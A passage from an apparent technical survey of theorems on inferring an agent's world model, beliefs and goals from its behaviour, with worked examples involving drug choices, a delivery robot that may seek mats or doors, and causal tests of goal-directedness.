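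Regret makes the switching point less exact. Suppose the true value of p₁ is 0.6 and the agent's expected score may fall 0.03 short of the best. Either drug is then acceptable when q is between 0.45 and 0.55, so the implied cure rate could be from 0.55 to 0.67. With a regret of 0.06, the range widens to 0.50 to 0.75. If p₀ were also in that range, the observer could not tell whether the condition mattered.

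These calculations assume that the observer can find each switching point exactly. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer needs if each shows only one action sampled from the agent's policy.

### What robustness requires of training

The theorem also implies a limit on what training can achieve. Suppose 40% of patients have a disease, and a thermometer reads high for 90% of them and for 10% of patients without it. A patient with a high reading has the disease with probability 86%. If a nurse has warmed the thermometer on a radiator, the reading is no longer evidence of disease and the probability returns to 40%, so the best guess changes from "ill" to "healthy". If high temperature caused the disease and the nurse had warmed the patient instead, the best guess would still be "ill".

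Pairs of readings and diagnoses cannot show whether the disease affects the readings or the readings affect the disease, so no training method can guarantee low regret under both kinds of change without further data or assumptions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden within generalisation. Readings from the changed setting might help even without diagnoses. For example, if doctors cured many patients and high readings became rarer, this would suggest that the disease affects the readings.

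Robustness to every local intervention is a demanding condition, since it includes interventions on variables the agent never sees. But it does not cover some changes that matter in practice, such as selection (for example, when a firm archives only some recordings) or the addition of new variables to the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to reveal a less complete causal model.

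### Agents that can pursue many goals

Most agents act repeatedly, and their actions affect what happens next. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion theorem for such agents. The agent sees the current state of an environment with finitely many states, and can get from any state to any other. Let P be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to another particular state. The observer can give the agent goals that chain up to n sub-goals in order, or that offer a choice between several chains. If the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its policy determines an estimate P̂ with

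|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer gets this estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a garden gate sometimes sticks when a delivery robot pushes it. The robot must turn left or right, then push the gate 20 times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the gate opens at most k times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the gate opens more than k times. Its first turn, made before it touches the gate, shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If it turns right when k is 6 or less and left when k is 7 or more, these turns alone imply that the gate typically opens about seven times in 20. For an optimal agent, this puts the probability of the gate opening on each push between about 33% and 38%.

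The bound on the error falls as 1/√n. For an optimal agent and an action that works half the time, the bound is 10 percentage points at n = 51 and 1 point at n = 5,001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must also have learned a lot if its goals are long enough, since its bound reaches 10 points at n = 501. In experiments, Richens and colleagues found that the average error fell at roughly the predicted rate, and that their method could recover accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the theorem's standard.

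The theorem has an important gap for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, the accident's probability is 0.1%, which is smaller than the bound of 0.14 percentage points at n = 1,001. A very capable agent could therefore treat the accident as impossible and still be within the bound.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not reveal any useful limits on these probabilities. The robot would push the gate rather than pull it whether pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 50%, or pushing works 2% of the time and pulling 1%.

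Skill at a single task reveals much less about the environment than skill at many. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who sees an optimal policy for one fixed reward and has no initial reason to favour any environment. With N states and m actions, the policy gives the observer exactly N log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For 100 states and four actions, this is 200 bits, the number needed to list one of four actions for each state. By comparison, the environment has 39,600 independent transition probabilities.

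### Extensions to other agents

Several later results relax the assumptions of these theorems. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the robust-agents theorem to decisions that affect the environment, such as when a self-driving car changes the traffic around it by occupying a lane. Ceriscioli and Mohan extract the causal model using the agent's optimal policies.

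Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem about multi-step goals to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin at every either-or choice would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on these goals without revealing anything about the environment. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, simpler goals offering a choice between just two chains are enough to make the error fall roughly as (log n)/n.

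The same paper extends the theorem to agents that cannot fully observe their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. The extension depends on the goals still referring to the hidden states. If they referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden environment. To pursue these goals, the agent only has to make the right first choice between the two chains. It can then wander at random until it has tried the relevant action often enough, and may succeed without knowing it. This strategy works only because the goals have no deadline.

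*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of low regret on every goal with low average regret over a set of test goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then limited by one term that shrinks as the goals get longer and another that is proportional to the average regret. Longer goals do not reduce the second term. When the agent cannot see the full state, low regret guarantees only that it tracks the differences the tests depend on, and several hidden environments may still fit its behaviour.

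Nayebi also shows that the recovered model predicts the effects of actions but is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose pushing and pulling each open a gate half the time. If the robot pushed the gate and it stayed shut, the model would not show whether pulling would have opened it.

### When a wrong model fits the behaviour

These theorems recover something close to the true environment because they assume that the agent is competent in it. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption eventually fails for any non-optimal deterministic agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. Whatever failure rate below 100% is permitted, the agent will exceed it on some sufficiently long goal. Small shortcomings can accumulate over a long task. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to complete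 each step has only 0.7% of the best agent's chance of completing 500 steps in a row.

Where the agent is not competent, its behaviour can point to the wrong model. Suppose it falls short of the best possible success rate by more than a fraction γ on every goal in some set. Lu and colleagues prove that it is possible to construct a false environment in which the same behaviour falls short by at most δ, for any δ smaller than γ. At least one transition probability in the false environment differs from the true one by more than

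(γ − δ) · V / ((2 − δ)n),

where V is the best success rate in the true environment. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, V = 0.9 and n = 10, this difference is about 2 percentage points. That is only a minimum, so the actual difference may be larger.

A robot that keeps pushing a rusted gate, for instance, behaves as a competent robot would if the gate opened easily. The robot may believe that the gate opens easily, or it may know that it doesn't and plan badly. Lu and colleagues note that poor performance alone is not enough to tell which.

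Lu and colleagues propose checking individual transitions instead of assuming that the agent is competent everywhere. They give the agent goals that depend on a single transition probability, then compare its choices with the known value of that probability. This identifies which parts of the environment the agent handles correctly, but the observer must already know those parts or be able to measure them. In a simulated maze, agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at transitions that had passed the check. When asked to use a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agents often got stuck in loops.

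### From beliefs to objectives

Both original theorems use a known goal and observed behaviour to recover a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues contrast this with *planning*, which uses a goal and a model to find a policy, and *inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses a policy and a model to infer a goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal cannot find it just by applying these theorems.

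Assuming the wrong goal also leads to wrong conclusions about beliefs, because many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour. In the first version of the treatment example, a switch at α = 0.5 implied that drug A cures 60% of patients with the condition. If the agent also cares about saving money and drug B is cheaper, choosing B might be worth 0.45 to it instead of 0.3. The same switch would then imply a cure rate of 90%.

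The theorems also don't show how the agent stores the recovered model, or whether it stores one at all. Richens and Everitt prove that a robust agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a causal model, which is a weaker claim than their statement that the agent "must have learned" one. A very large table of situations and responses could contain nearly the same information without anything resembling a causal graph. In the treatment example, the observer, not the agent, wrote down and solved the equations.

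Even an agent with a correct causal model may pursue an unintended goal. Suppose two delivery robots both know that mats normally lie at doors, but one seeks doors and the other seeks mats. When only the door or only the mat is visible, both robots go to it. When they learn that someone has moved the mat to the gate, the door-seeker ignores the mat and the mat-seeker goes to the gate. Each robot responds correctly for its own goal, and both rely on the same causal arrow from door to mat. A better causal model would help the mat-seeker find mats more reliably, but would give it no reason to seek doors.

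A designer could still expose the mat-seeker by moving the mat and counting how many parcels reach the door. The theorem cannot replace this test in ruling out the unintended goal, because it assumes that the robot has already passed the test.

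## How much of an agent's future behaviour can be inferred from its past behaviour?

Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an agent that can pursue many different goals determines a model of its environment, but an observer must set the agent's goals to extract that model. Most observers have only records of an agent in its training environment and want to predict what it will do elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on such predictions. Sometimes an observer can infer from the records that the agent will avoid a particular decision, but often every decision remains possible.

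### Grounding and the preference gap

In Bellot and colleagues' setup, an agent sees a context c, such as a patient's symptoms, and makes the decision d with the highest expected utility according to its internal causal model. Utility Y lies between 0 and 1. The observer sees the contexts, decisions and utilities but not the model, and therefore needs an assumption that connects the model to these data.

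An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct there. Let V be all the recorded variables, P_d their true distribution when somebody sets the decision to d, and P̂_d the distribution according to the agent's model. Grounding means that

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d.

This is reasonable for an agent that learned by reinforcement in that environment, because it has seen the consequences of each decision. The observer must have seen those consequences too, so the records have to include every decision in every context at least occasionally.

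Grounding doesn't determine what the agent expects if something other than its own decision changes. Suppose a change σ fixes some variable Z at the value z. The *preference gap* between decisions d and d\* is the difference in expected utility under the agent's model (marked by hats):

Δ = Ê[Y | do(σ, d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ, d\*), c].

The observer finds the smallest value of Δ across all models that fit the records. If that value is positive, the agent won't choose d\*. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety when the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

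### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure Z, coded as 0 or 1, also affects whether a patient recovers (Y = 1). Five kinds of patient are equally common, but the records don't show each patient's kind. A hospital is considering the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The table shows outcomes in training and the predictions of two possible internal models, A and B, for patients on the second drug.

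| Kind of patient | Z in training | Training, treatment 0 | Training, treatment 1 | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

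Both models reproduce the training results exactly, and an agent with either would choose treatment 1 in training. They also make the same predictions for patients of kinds 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. The training records include the other patients' responses only when their blood pressure is 0. With the second drug, an agent with model A would still choose treatment 1, but an agent with model B would switch to treatment 0.

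### What the training records rule out

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem covers any change that fixes Z at z. For a decision d, let q_d be the share of training cases in which the agent saw c and Z already equalled z, m_d the average utility in those cases, and r_d the share of training cases in which Z had some other value. The observer can rule out d\* in context c if and only if some other decision d satisfies

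m_d · q_d / (q_d + r_d) > (m_d\* · q_d\* + r_d\*) / (q_d\* + r_d\*).

The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the agent's model, and the right side is the highest that d\* could have. The left side minus the right side is the smallest possible preference gap. Fixing Z at z changes nothing in the cases counted in q_d, so grounding determines them.

The records don't show what would happen if Z were z in the cases counted in r_d. The bound therefore assumes the worst case, in which they would all have context c, with utility 0 under d and 1 under d\*. This is why r appears in both denominators but only one numerator.

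In the medical example there is no context, so both denominators equal 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1. Its expected utility with the second drug is therefore at least 0.4, and at most 1 if it also works for everyone else. Treatment 0 worked for half of those patients, so its expected utility is between 0.2 and 0.8. The smallest possible gaps are

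- treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
- treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Model B produces a gap of exactly −0.4, so no other analysis of the same records could raise that bound. The records still provide some information, since without them either gap could be as low as −1.

No treatment results could have made this agent predictable. Even if treatment 1 had cured every patient with Z = 1 and treatment 0 had cured none, the bound would have been 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. An agent that sees no context can be predicted only if the value that the change imposes occurs in more than half of the training cases. Suppose instead that Z was 1 for 90% of patients, and that treatment 1 cured 80% of those patients and treatment 0 cured 30%. Treatment 1 would then score at least 0.72 and treatment 0 at most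 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

The bound is much worse for the delivery robot. If one house in a thousand has its mat at the gate, the bound for moving every mat to the gate is at most −0.998. This is true even if the observer knows that the robot wants parcels at doors, because the robot might believe that moving a mat changes which deliveries succeed.

The formula doesn't depend on how often the agent chose each treatment. An observer could calculate the same bounds from a clinical trial that didn't involve the agent. The observer needs grounding to draw conclusions about the agent from these facts about patients, so an observer who is wrong about grounding will be wrong about the predictions.

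Bellot and colleagues therefore also consider agents whose beliefs are only roughly correct. If the agent's probability for any event may be wrong by up to 0.1, they estimate that the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. These estimates come from sampling possible beliefs, which can miss extreme cases. The exact worst cases are −0.6 and −0.9. If the agent also ignores differences in utility smaller than some λ, the observer can rule out a decision only when the bound exceeds λ. All these results assume unlimited records and an environment without feedback loops.

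### More environments, vaguer changes and causal assumptions

Records from other environments help when experimenters there have already fixed some of the variables that the new change will fix. Suppose a drug will set both blood pressure and heart rate to 1. In the ordinary records, both are 1 for only 30% of patients, so the records don't show how the other 70% would respond. In an earlier trial, doctors set blood pressure to 1, and heart rate was then 1 for 80% of patients. Among patients on treatment 1, 60% had a heart rate of 1 and recovered, compared with 20% of those on treatment 0. With the new drug, the recovery rate must therefore be at least 60% on treatment 1. On treatment 0 it can be at most 40%, even if the 20% of patients whose heart rate was not 1 in the trial all recover. The observer can rule out the agent choosing treatment 0, provided that the agent is grounded in the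 trial as well.

Bellot and colleagues generalise this calculation in their second theorem. They combine the highest lower limit for one decision with the lowest upper limit for the other, even if these come from different environments. They prove that the resulting bound is at least as informative as the one from the original environment alone.

Vague information about a change has the opposite effect. By the third theorem, if the agent learns that something has altered the causes of Z, but not how, the observer can rule out nothing, whatever the records contain. For example, the agent might take the news to mean that every patient's blood pressure has switched to the other value. No record shows how the same patient would respond at that value. In the agent's model, treatment 1 could therefore fail for everyone and treatment 0 work for everyone, or the reverse, so the preference gap could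 be anywhere from −1 to 1.

The agent's behaviour becomes somewhat more predictable if it is told how common each context is after the change. For example, if the hospital knows that Z is 1 for 90% of its older patients, compared with 40% of patients in training, the gap in favour of treatment 1 among those with Z = 1 is at least 1 − 1.4/0.9, or about −0.56. The lower bound on the gap in the other direction is still −1. These bounds aren't the tightest possible, so the agent may be more predictable than they imply.

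Causal assumptions can help much more. If blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause, patients whose blood pressure was already 1 show what would happen to everybody on the second drug. Treatment 1 would score 1 and treatment 0 would score 0.5, so the agent must choose treatment 1. This assumption rules out both model A and model B.

A weaker assumption may be enough. Bellot and colleagues consider the case where there is no hidden common cause among patients who share some recorded characteristic, such as whether they exercise. Suppose half of the patients with Z = 1 exercise, and that treatment 0 cures 70% of those who do and 30% of those who don't, while treatment 1 cures everyone. The second drug might change how many people exercise. From the records, the new share must be between 20% and 80%, so treatment 0 scores between 0.38 and 0.62, and the observer can still predict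 that the agent will choose treatment 1. But the agent has to share the assumption. If its model includes a hidden common cause that doesn't exist, an observer who knows the truth about blood pressure will predict the wrong treatment.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether an agent believes that its decisions are unfair. Let Z now be membership of a protected group, with values z₀ and z₁. Bellot and colleagues define the *counterfactual fairness gap* as

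Υ(d, c) = Ê[Y_{d,z₁} | z₀, c] − Ê[Y_d | z₀, c].

This gap is how much better people in group z₀ would have fared, according to the agent's model, had they belonged to group z₁. The records never show the same person in both groups, so the average outcome they would have had in z₁ can be anything from 0 to 1. If 30% of people in group z₀ recover under treatment d, the gap lies between −0.3 and 0.7. The range is always 1 wide and includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the agent considers a decision unfair, or that it considers one close to fair.

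Bellot and colleagues show that the records do constrain a belief about *direct discrimination*, which compares the effects of setting group membership to z₁ and to z₀ while holding the context fixed. The constraint is weak, however. Suppose the two groups are equally large, everyone has the same context, and 90% of group z₁ recover but only 30% of group z₀. The difference between the two effects could still be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. Their formula implies that this range, too, always includes zero and is at least 1 wide.

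Behaviour reveals more about perceived harm. A decision d harms a patient, in the counterfactual sense, if the patient would have done better under a default decision d₀. When outcomes are simply good or bad, the harm that the agent expects is the probability that d₀ would succeed and d would fail. If E_d and E_d₀ are the success rates of the two decisions, this probability lies between

max(0, E_d₀ − E_d) and min(E_d₀, 1 − E_d).

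In the medical example without the second drug, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. If treatment 0 is the default, the agent must believe that treatment 1 harms between 0% and 40% of patients. If treatment 1 is the default, it must believe that treatment 0 harms between 20% and 60%. In that second case, an observer could be sure that a grounded agent which chose treatment 0 expected to harm at least a fifth of its patients. The formula printed in the paper differs from the one used here because it bounds the probability that both treatments succeed, though it happens to give the same 0% to 40% range when treatment 0 is the default.

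### When the agent pursues a proxy

The predictions so far assume that the agent pursues the recorded utility Y. It may instead have learned to pursue an unrecorded proxy Y\*. In the medical example, Y could be a biomarker and Y\* the system's own notion of a patient's health. If the observer assumes nothing about how Y and Y\* are related, the preference gap can again be anywhere from −1 to 1.

Bellot and colleagues suppose that a good biomarker usually counts as health by the agent's standard too, whatever the treatment:

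P_d(Y\* = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z) ≥ α.

With α = 0.9, treatment 1 must score at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on the proxy when the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1. Treatment 0 may score as much as 1, because the assumption allows the agent to count patients with bad biomarkers as healthy. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the observer knows the agent's utility. The gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82, compared with −0.8. With α = 0, both bounds are −1 and therefore uninformative.

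These bounds have the form α · P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) − 1, which can't be positive, so this assumption alone never lets an observer rule out a decision, however strong the link or good the data. The observer also needs a limit on how often the proxy is satisfied when the measured utility is not. In the hospital where 90% of patients already had Z = 1, suppose the agent counts at most 10% of patients with bad biomarkers as healthy. Treatment 1 then scores at least 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648 on the proxy, while treatment 0 scores at most 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.63 + 0.10 = 0.433. The observer can therefore rule out treatment 0 without knowing exactly what the agent is pursuing.

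Both assumptions concern only the training environment. The observer doesn't need to know how the proxy and the measured utility will be related after the change, because the bounds allow for the worst case consistent with the records. For the same reason, even a perfect link in training may be useless for predicting the agent's choices after the change. The delivery robot's mat is a perfect proxy in training, but no record shows a mat at the gate, so the bounds rule out no choice once somebody moves it there.

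The strength of the link is also hard to establish. If an agent chooses treatment 1 throughout training, we can infer only that its proxy favours treatment 1 on average, not that 90% of patients with good biomarkers count as healthy by its standard. Asking the agent might help if it is a language model, but Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because what a model says may not match what it does.

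### Pairs of goals and beliefs

An observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs also faces the ambiguity that Levine describes, in which many pairs of the two fit the same behaviour. It arises because an agent that maximises expected utility ranks each action a by

Σₛ P(s) · u(s, a),

where s is the state of the world. Choices depend only on the products of probability and utility, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

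Suppose one agent believes that 20% of patients have a hidden condition, and values all cures equally. Another believes that 50% have it, but values curing a patient without the condition four times as much as curing one with it. Both therefore give four times as much weight to the group without the condition, so they choose the same treatments. If both move to a new hospital and learn that half of its patients have the condition, the second agent keeps choosing as before, while the first now weights the groups equally and may choose differently. An observer who knew the true share at the original hospital was 20%, and could assume that the agent's beliefs there were correct, could have ruled out the second agent in advance.

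### Pairs of goals and planners

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses well by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption too. They write about inferring what people want, but their argument also applies to other agents. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skills and biases. They assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, so further observation can't help.

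For every reward function there is a planner that produces π, because a planner can simply produce π whatever the reward is. Three other combinations need very little beyond the policy itself:

- a reward of zero for everything, with the planner that always produces π
- a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward.

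This ambiguity could lead a system that tries to act on a person's behalf to serve that person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever such a system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose among planner-reward pairs that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do with explanations. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. The three combinations above add only a few instructions to π, so they are about as simple as possible. An accurate account of somebody's values and biases has to specify more, so a preference for simplicity would count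 against it.

Favouring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner p and reward R produce the policy π, then so do the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. The reversal takes only a few extra instructions. These arguments are partly informal because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the accurate account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, but nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely.

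Someone who only wants to forecast an agent's behaviour doesn't need to know whether it has a particular goal or the opposite one, because each goal can be paired with a planner that yields the same forecasts. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to having two physical theories whose predictions are always identical. No data could show which is right, but a physicist can use either. Which goal is right does matter for a system that adopts the inferred goal as its own, because with the opposite goal it would work against the person it was meant to help.

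### Assumptions that narrow the set

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't come from observation alone. Some of these are modest. People often agree about when somebody is behaving irrationally, which suggests they already share many such assumptions.

The choice of assumption matters, though. Many methods for inferring rewards assume *noisy rationality*, which makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value. If a patient skips a daily tablet on nine days out of ten, these methods infer that the patient values skipping it ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than taking it. If the patient wanted the tablets but kept forgetting them, this estimate would be wrong, and a longer record would only make it more precise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Owain Evans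 and colleagues showing that systematic errors can mislead such inference. Evans and colleagues instead inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead.

For a trained robot that follows a moved mat to the gate, a few assumptions eliminate most of the obvious explanations:

| Explanation | Assumption that rules it out |
|---|---|
| It seeks mats and plans well | None of those below |
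| It seeks doors but believes that a mat always marks one | It knows that mats can lie away from doors |
| It dislikes mats but always takes its least preferred option | Its choices tend to serve its goal |
| It has no preference and goes to mats regardless | Its choices depend on its goal |

The robot's developer can defend some of these assumptions better than an observer who has only seen the robot move. If the developer knows that training rewarded successful deliveries, they have good reason to doubt that the robot always takes its least preferred option, although no recording of its behaviour could prove this. Knowing how the robot was trained doesn't show whether it seeks doors or mats, because training rewarded both equally. Before moving the mat, the developer could give the robot experience of houses where mats lie away from doors. If it learned to find doors without mats there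 but still followed the mat to the gate, mistaking mats for doors would no longer explain its behaviour well.

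## Can a learned goal be defined and tested in causal terms?

Moving mats helps an observer choose between explanations of a robot's behaviour, but those explanations still use words such as "seeks" and "prefers" loosely. Researchers have proposed several ways to define such words within a causal model. The definitions make some tests of a goal more precise and show where the tests can go wrong.

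### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

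Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but ice makes it slip the opposite way 25% of the time, so its final position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. Going right succeeds with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

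and going left with probability 0.3.

The ordinary causal graph is D → X → U. For each variable, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* that determines how the variable depends on its causes. X̃ is the chance of slipping, Ũ is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. Carrying the mouse to the left square once is an intervention on X. Making the ice more slippery in every trial, so that the mouse can learn about it, is an intervention on X̃.

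The discovery procedure holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one of them, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. When q falls to 0.1, going left becomes the better choice, so the decision rule changes and the procedure draws an arrow from Ũ to D̃. Lowering p to 0.25 instead also changes the rule, so the procedure draws an arrow from X̃ to D̃.

Further experiments separate ends from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. Position therefore mattered only as a means to the cheese. The cheese has no further effects in this model, so the mouse's response to Ũ can't be explained by something the cheese leads to. The procedure also checks that this response disappears when the mouse's choice has no effect on anything, then labels D a decision and U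 a utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. The experimenter must be able to change every mechanism freely. Agents must respond optimally to each change and never switch between equally good rules without a reason.

The procedure can reveal influence that an ordinary diagram does not show. Kenton and colleagues consider a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. They point out that developers often fit such models to past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By their test, the recommender may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although earlier researchers had suggested that it would have no incentive to change them.

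### How well a goal predicts behaviour

This test gives a yes-or-no answer that depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the same causal model can be drawn with or without those labels, and that the test finds an agent in only one of the drawings. They instead propose a measure of degree, in which a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it pursues that function helps predict its behaviour.

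To make the prediction, they consider every level of utility the system could achieve and, for each level, take the most random policy that achieves it. This allows for incompetent agents as well as optimal ones. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

π̂(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s]),

where β sets how strongly the policy favours high utility. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of the actual policy π is

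MEG(π) = max over π̂ of E_π[ log π̂(d | s) − log(1/n) ],

where n is the number of options. The second term is the accuracy of a random guess. For a series of decisions, the bracket becomes a sum over all of them.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting π̂ also gives this move a probability of 80%. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance would distinguish avoidance from pursuit.

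MEG can't distinguish the two candidate goals on the delivery robot's training route. If the robot has four possible drop-off points and always picks the one with both a door and a mat, it scores ln 4, or about 1.39, for each goal. If an experimenter then places the mats at random, a mat-seeking robot still scores 1.39 for mats but 0 for doors. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it is measured. They suggest that applying MEG to data from interventions might help, but leave this to future work.

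An optimal policy may appear to pursue a narrower goal than the one it was optimised for. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues calculated optimal policies for reaching any square in a goal region. With one goal square, the policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. With four, it scored only 18.9, because more policies do well when the task is easier. But when they used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the four-square policy, the policy scored 35.4 for that function. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that valued only those squares predicted it better. Blocking the nearest squares would test whether the policy also pursues the others.

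MEG also separates means from ends poorly. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some intermediate variables account for all of the association between a system's decisions and an outcome, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can tell means from ends because it cuts the link between the intermediate variables and the outcome.

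### Reasons for acting

Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. When an agent has several reasons, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the other action just as good.

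This definition refers to the agent's beliefs and utility. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that doesn't require the observer to know the utility function. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and prefers its usual policy to the alternative only when that policy earns strictly more utility.

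Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun. The original agent kept running to the end of the level even with a coin placed directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. They also tried it on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so according to the test it had intended to get the user to seek help.

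Guaranteeing an outcome helps identify a learner's goal only if it doesn't also guarantee the rival goal. Suppose a delivery robot may want parcels either at the door or on the mat, and a neighbour promises to carry every parcel to the door, wherever the robot leaves it. A robot that wanted parcels at the door could save its battery and stop at the gate. But on the training route the mat is at the door, so a robot that wanted parcels on the mat could stop at the gate too. The test can distinguish the two goals only if the mat is somewhere else.

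### The choice of variables

All these definitions depend on which variables the modeller includes. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer draws a blueprint, which determines how a thermometer is built and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the correctness of the readings instead makes the thermometer the utility.

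These answers don't conflict, because the designer chose a blueprint to get the right thermometer and wanted that thermometer for its correct readings. Kenton and colleagues treat choosing variables as a way of framing the question. They advise modellers to include the aspects of the world that matter to them, such as mats for an owner who worries about mats, and to use only variables they know how to measure and change.

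A more serious problem is a variable that nobody thought to include, such as the colour channel that some agents used to recognise a yellow line. A low MEG score may mean only that the observer measured the wrong variables, and MacDermott and colleagues warn against treating it as proof that a system has no goal. A high score can also be uninformative if the wrong variable is included. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would reveal little.

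### Policies that no longer change

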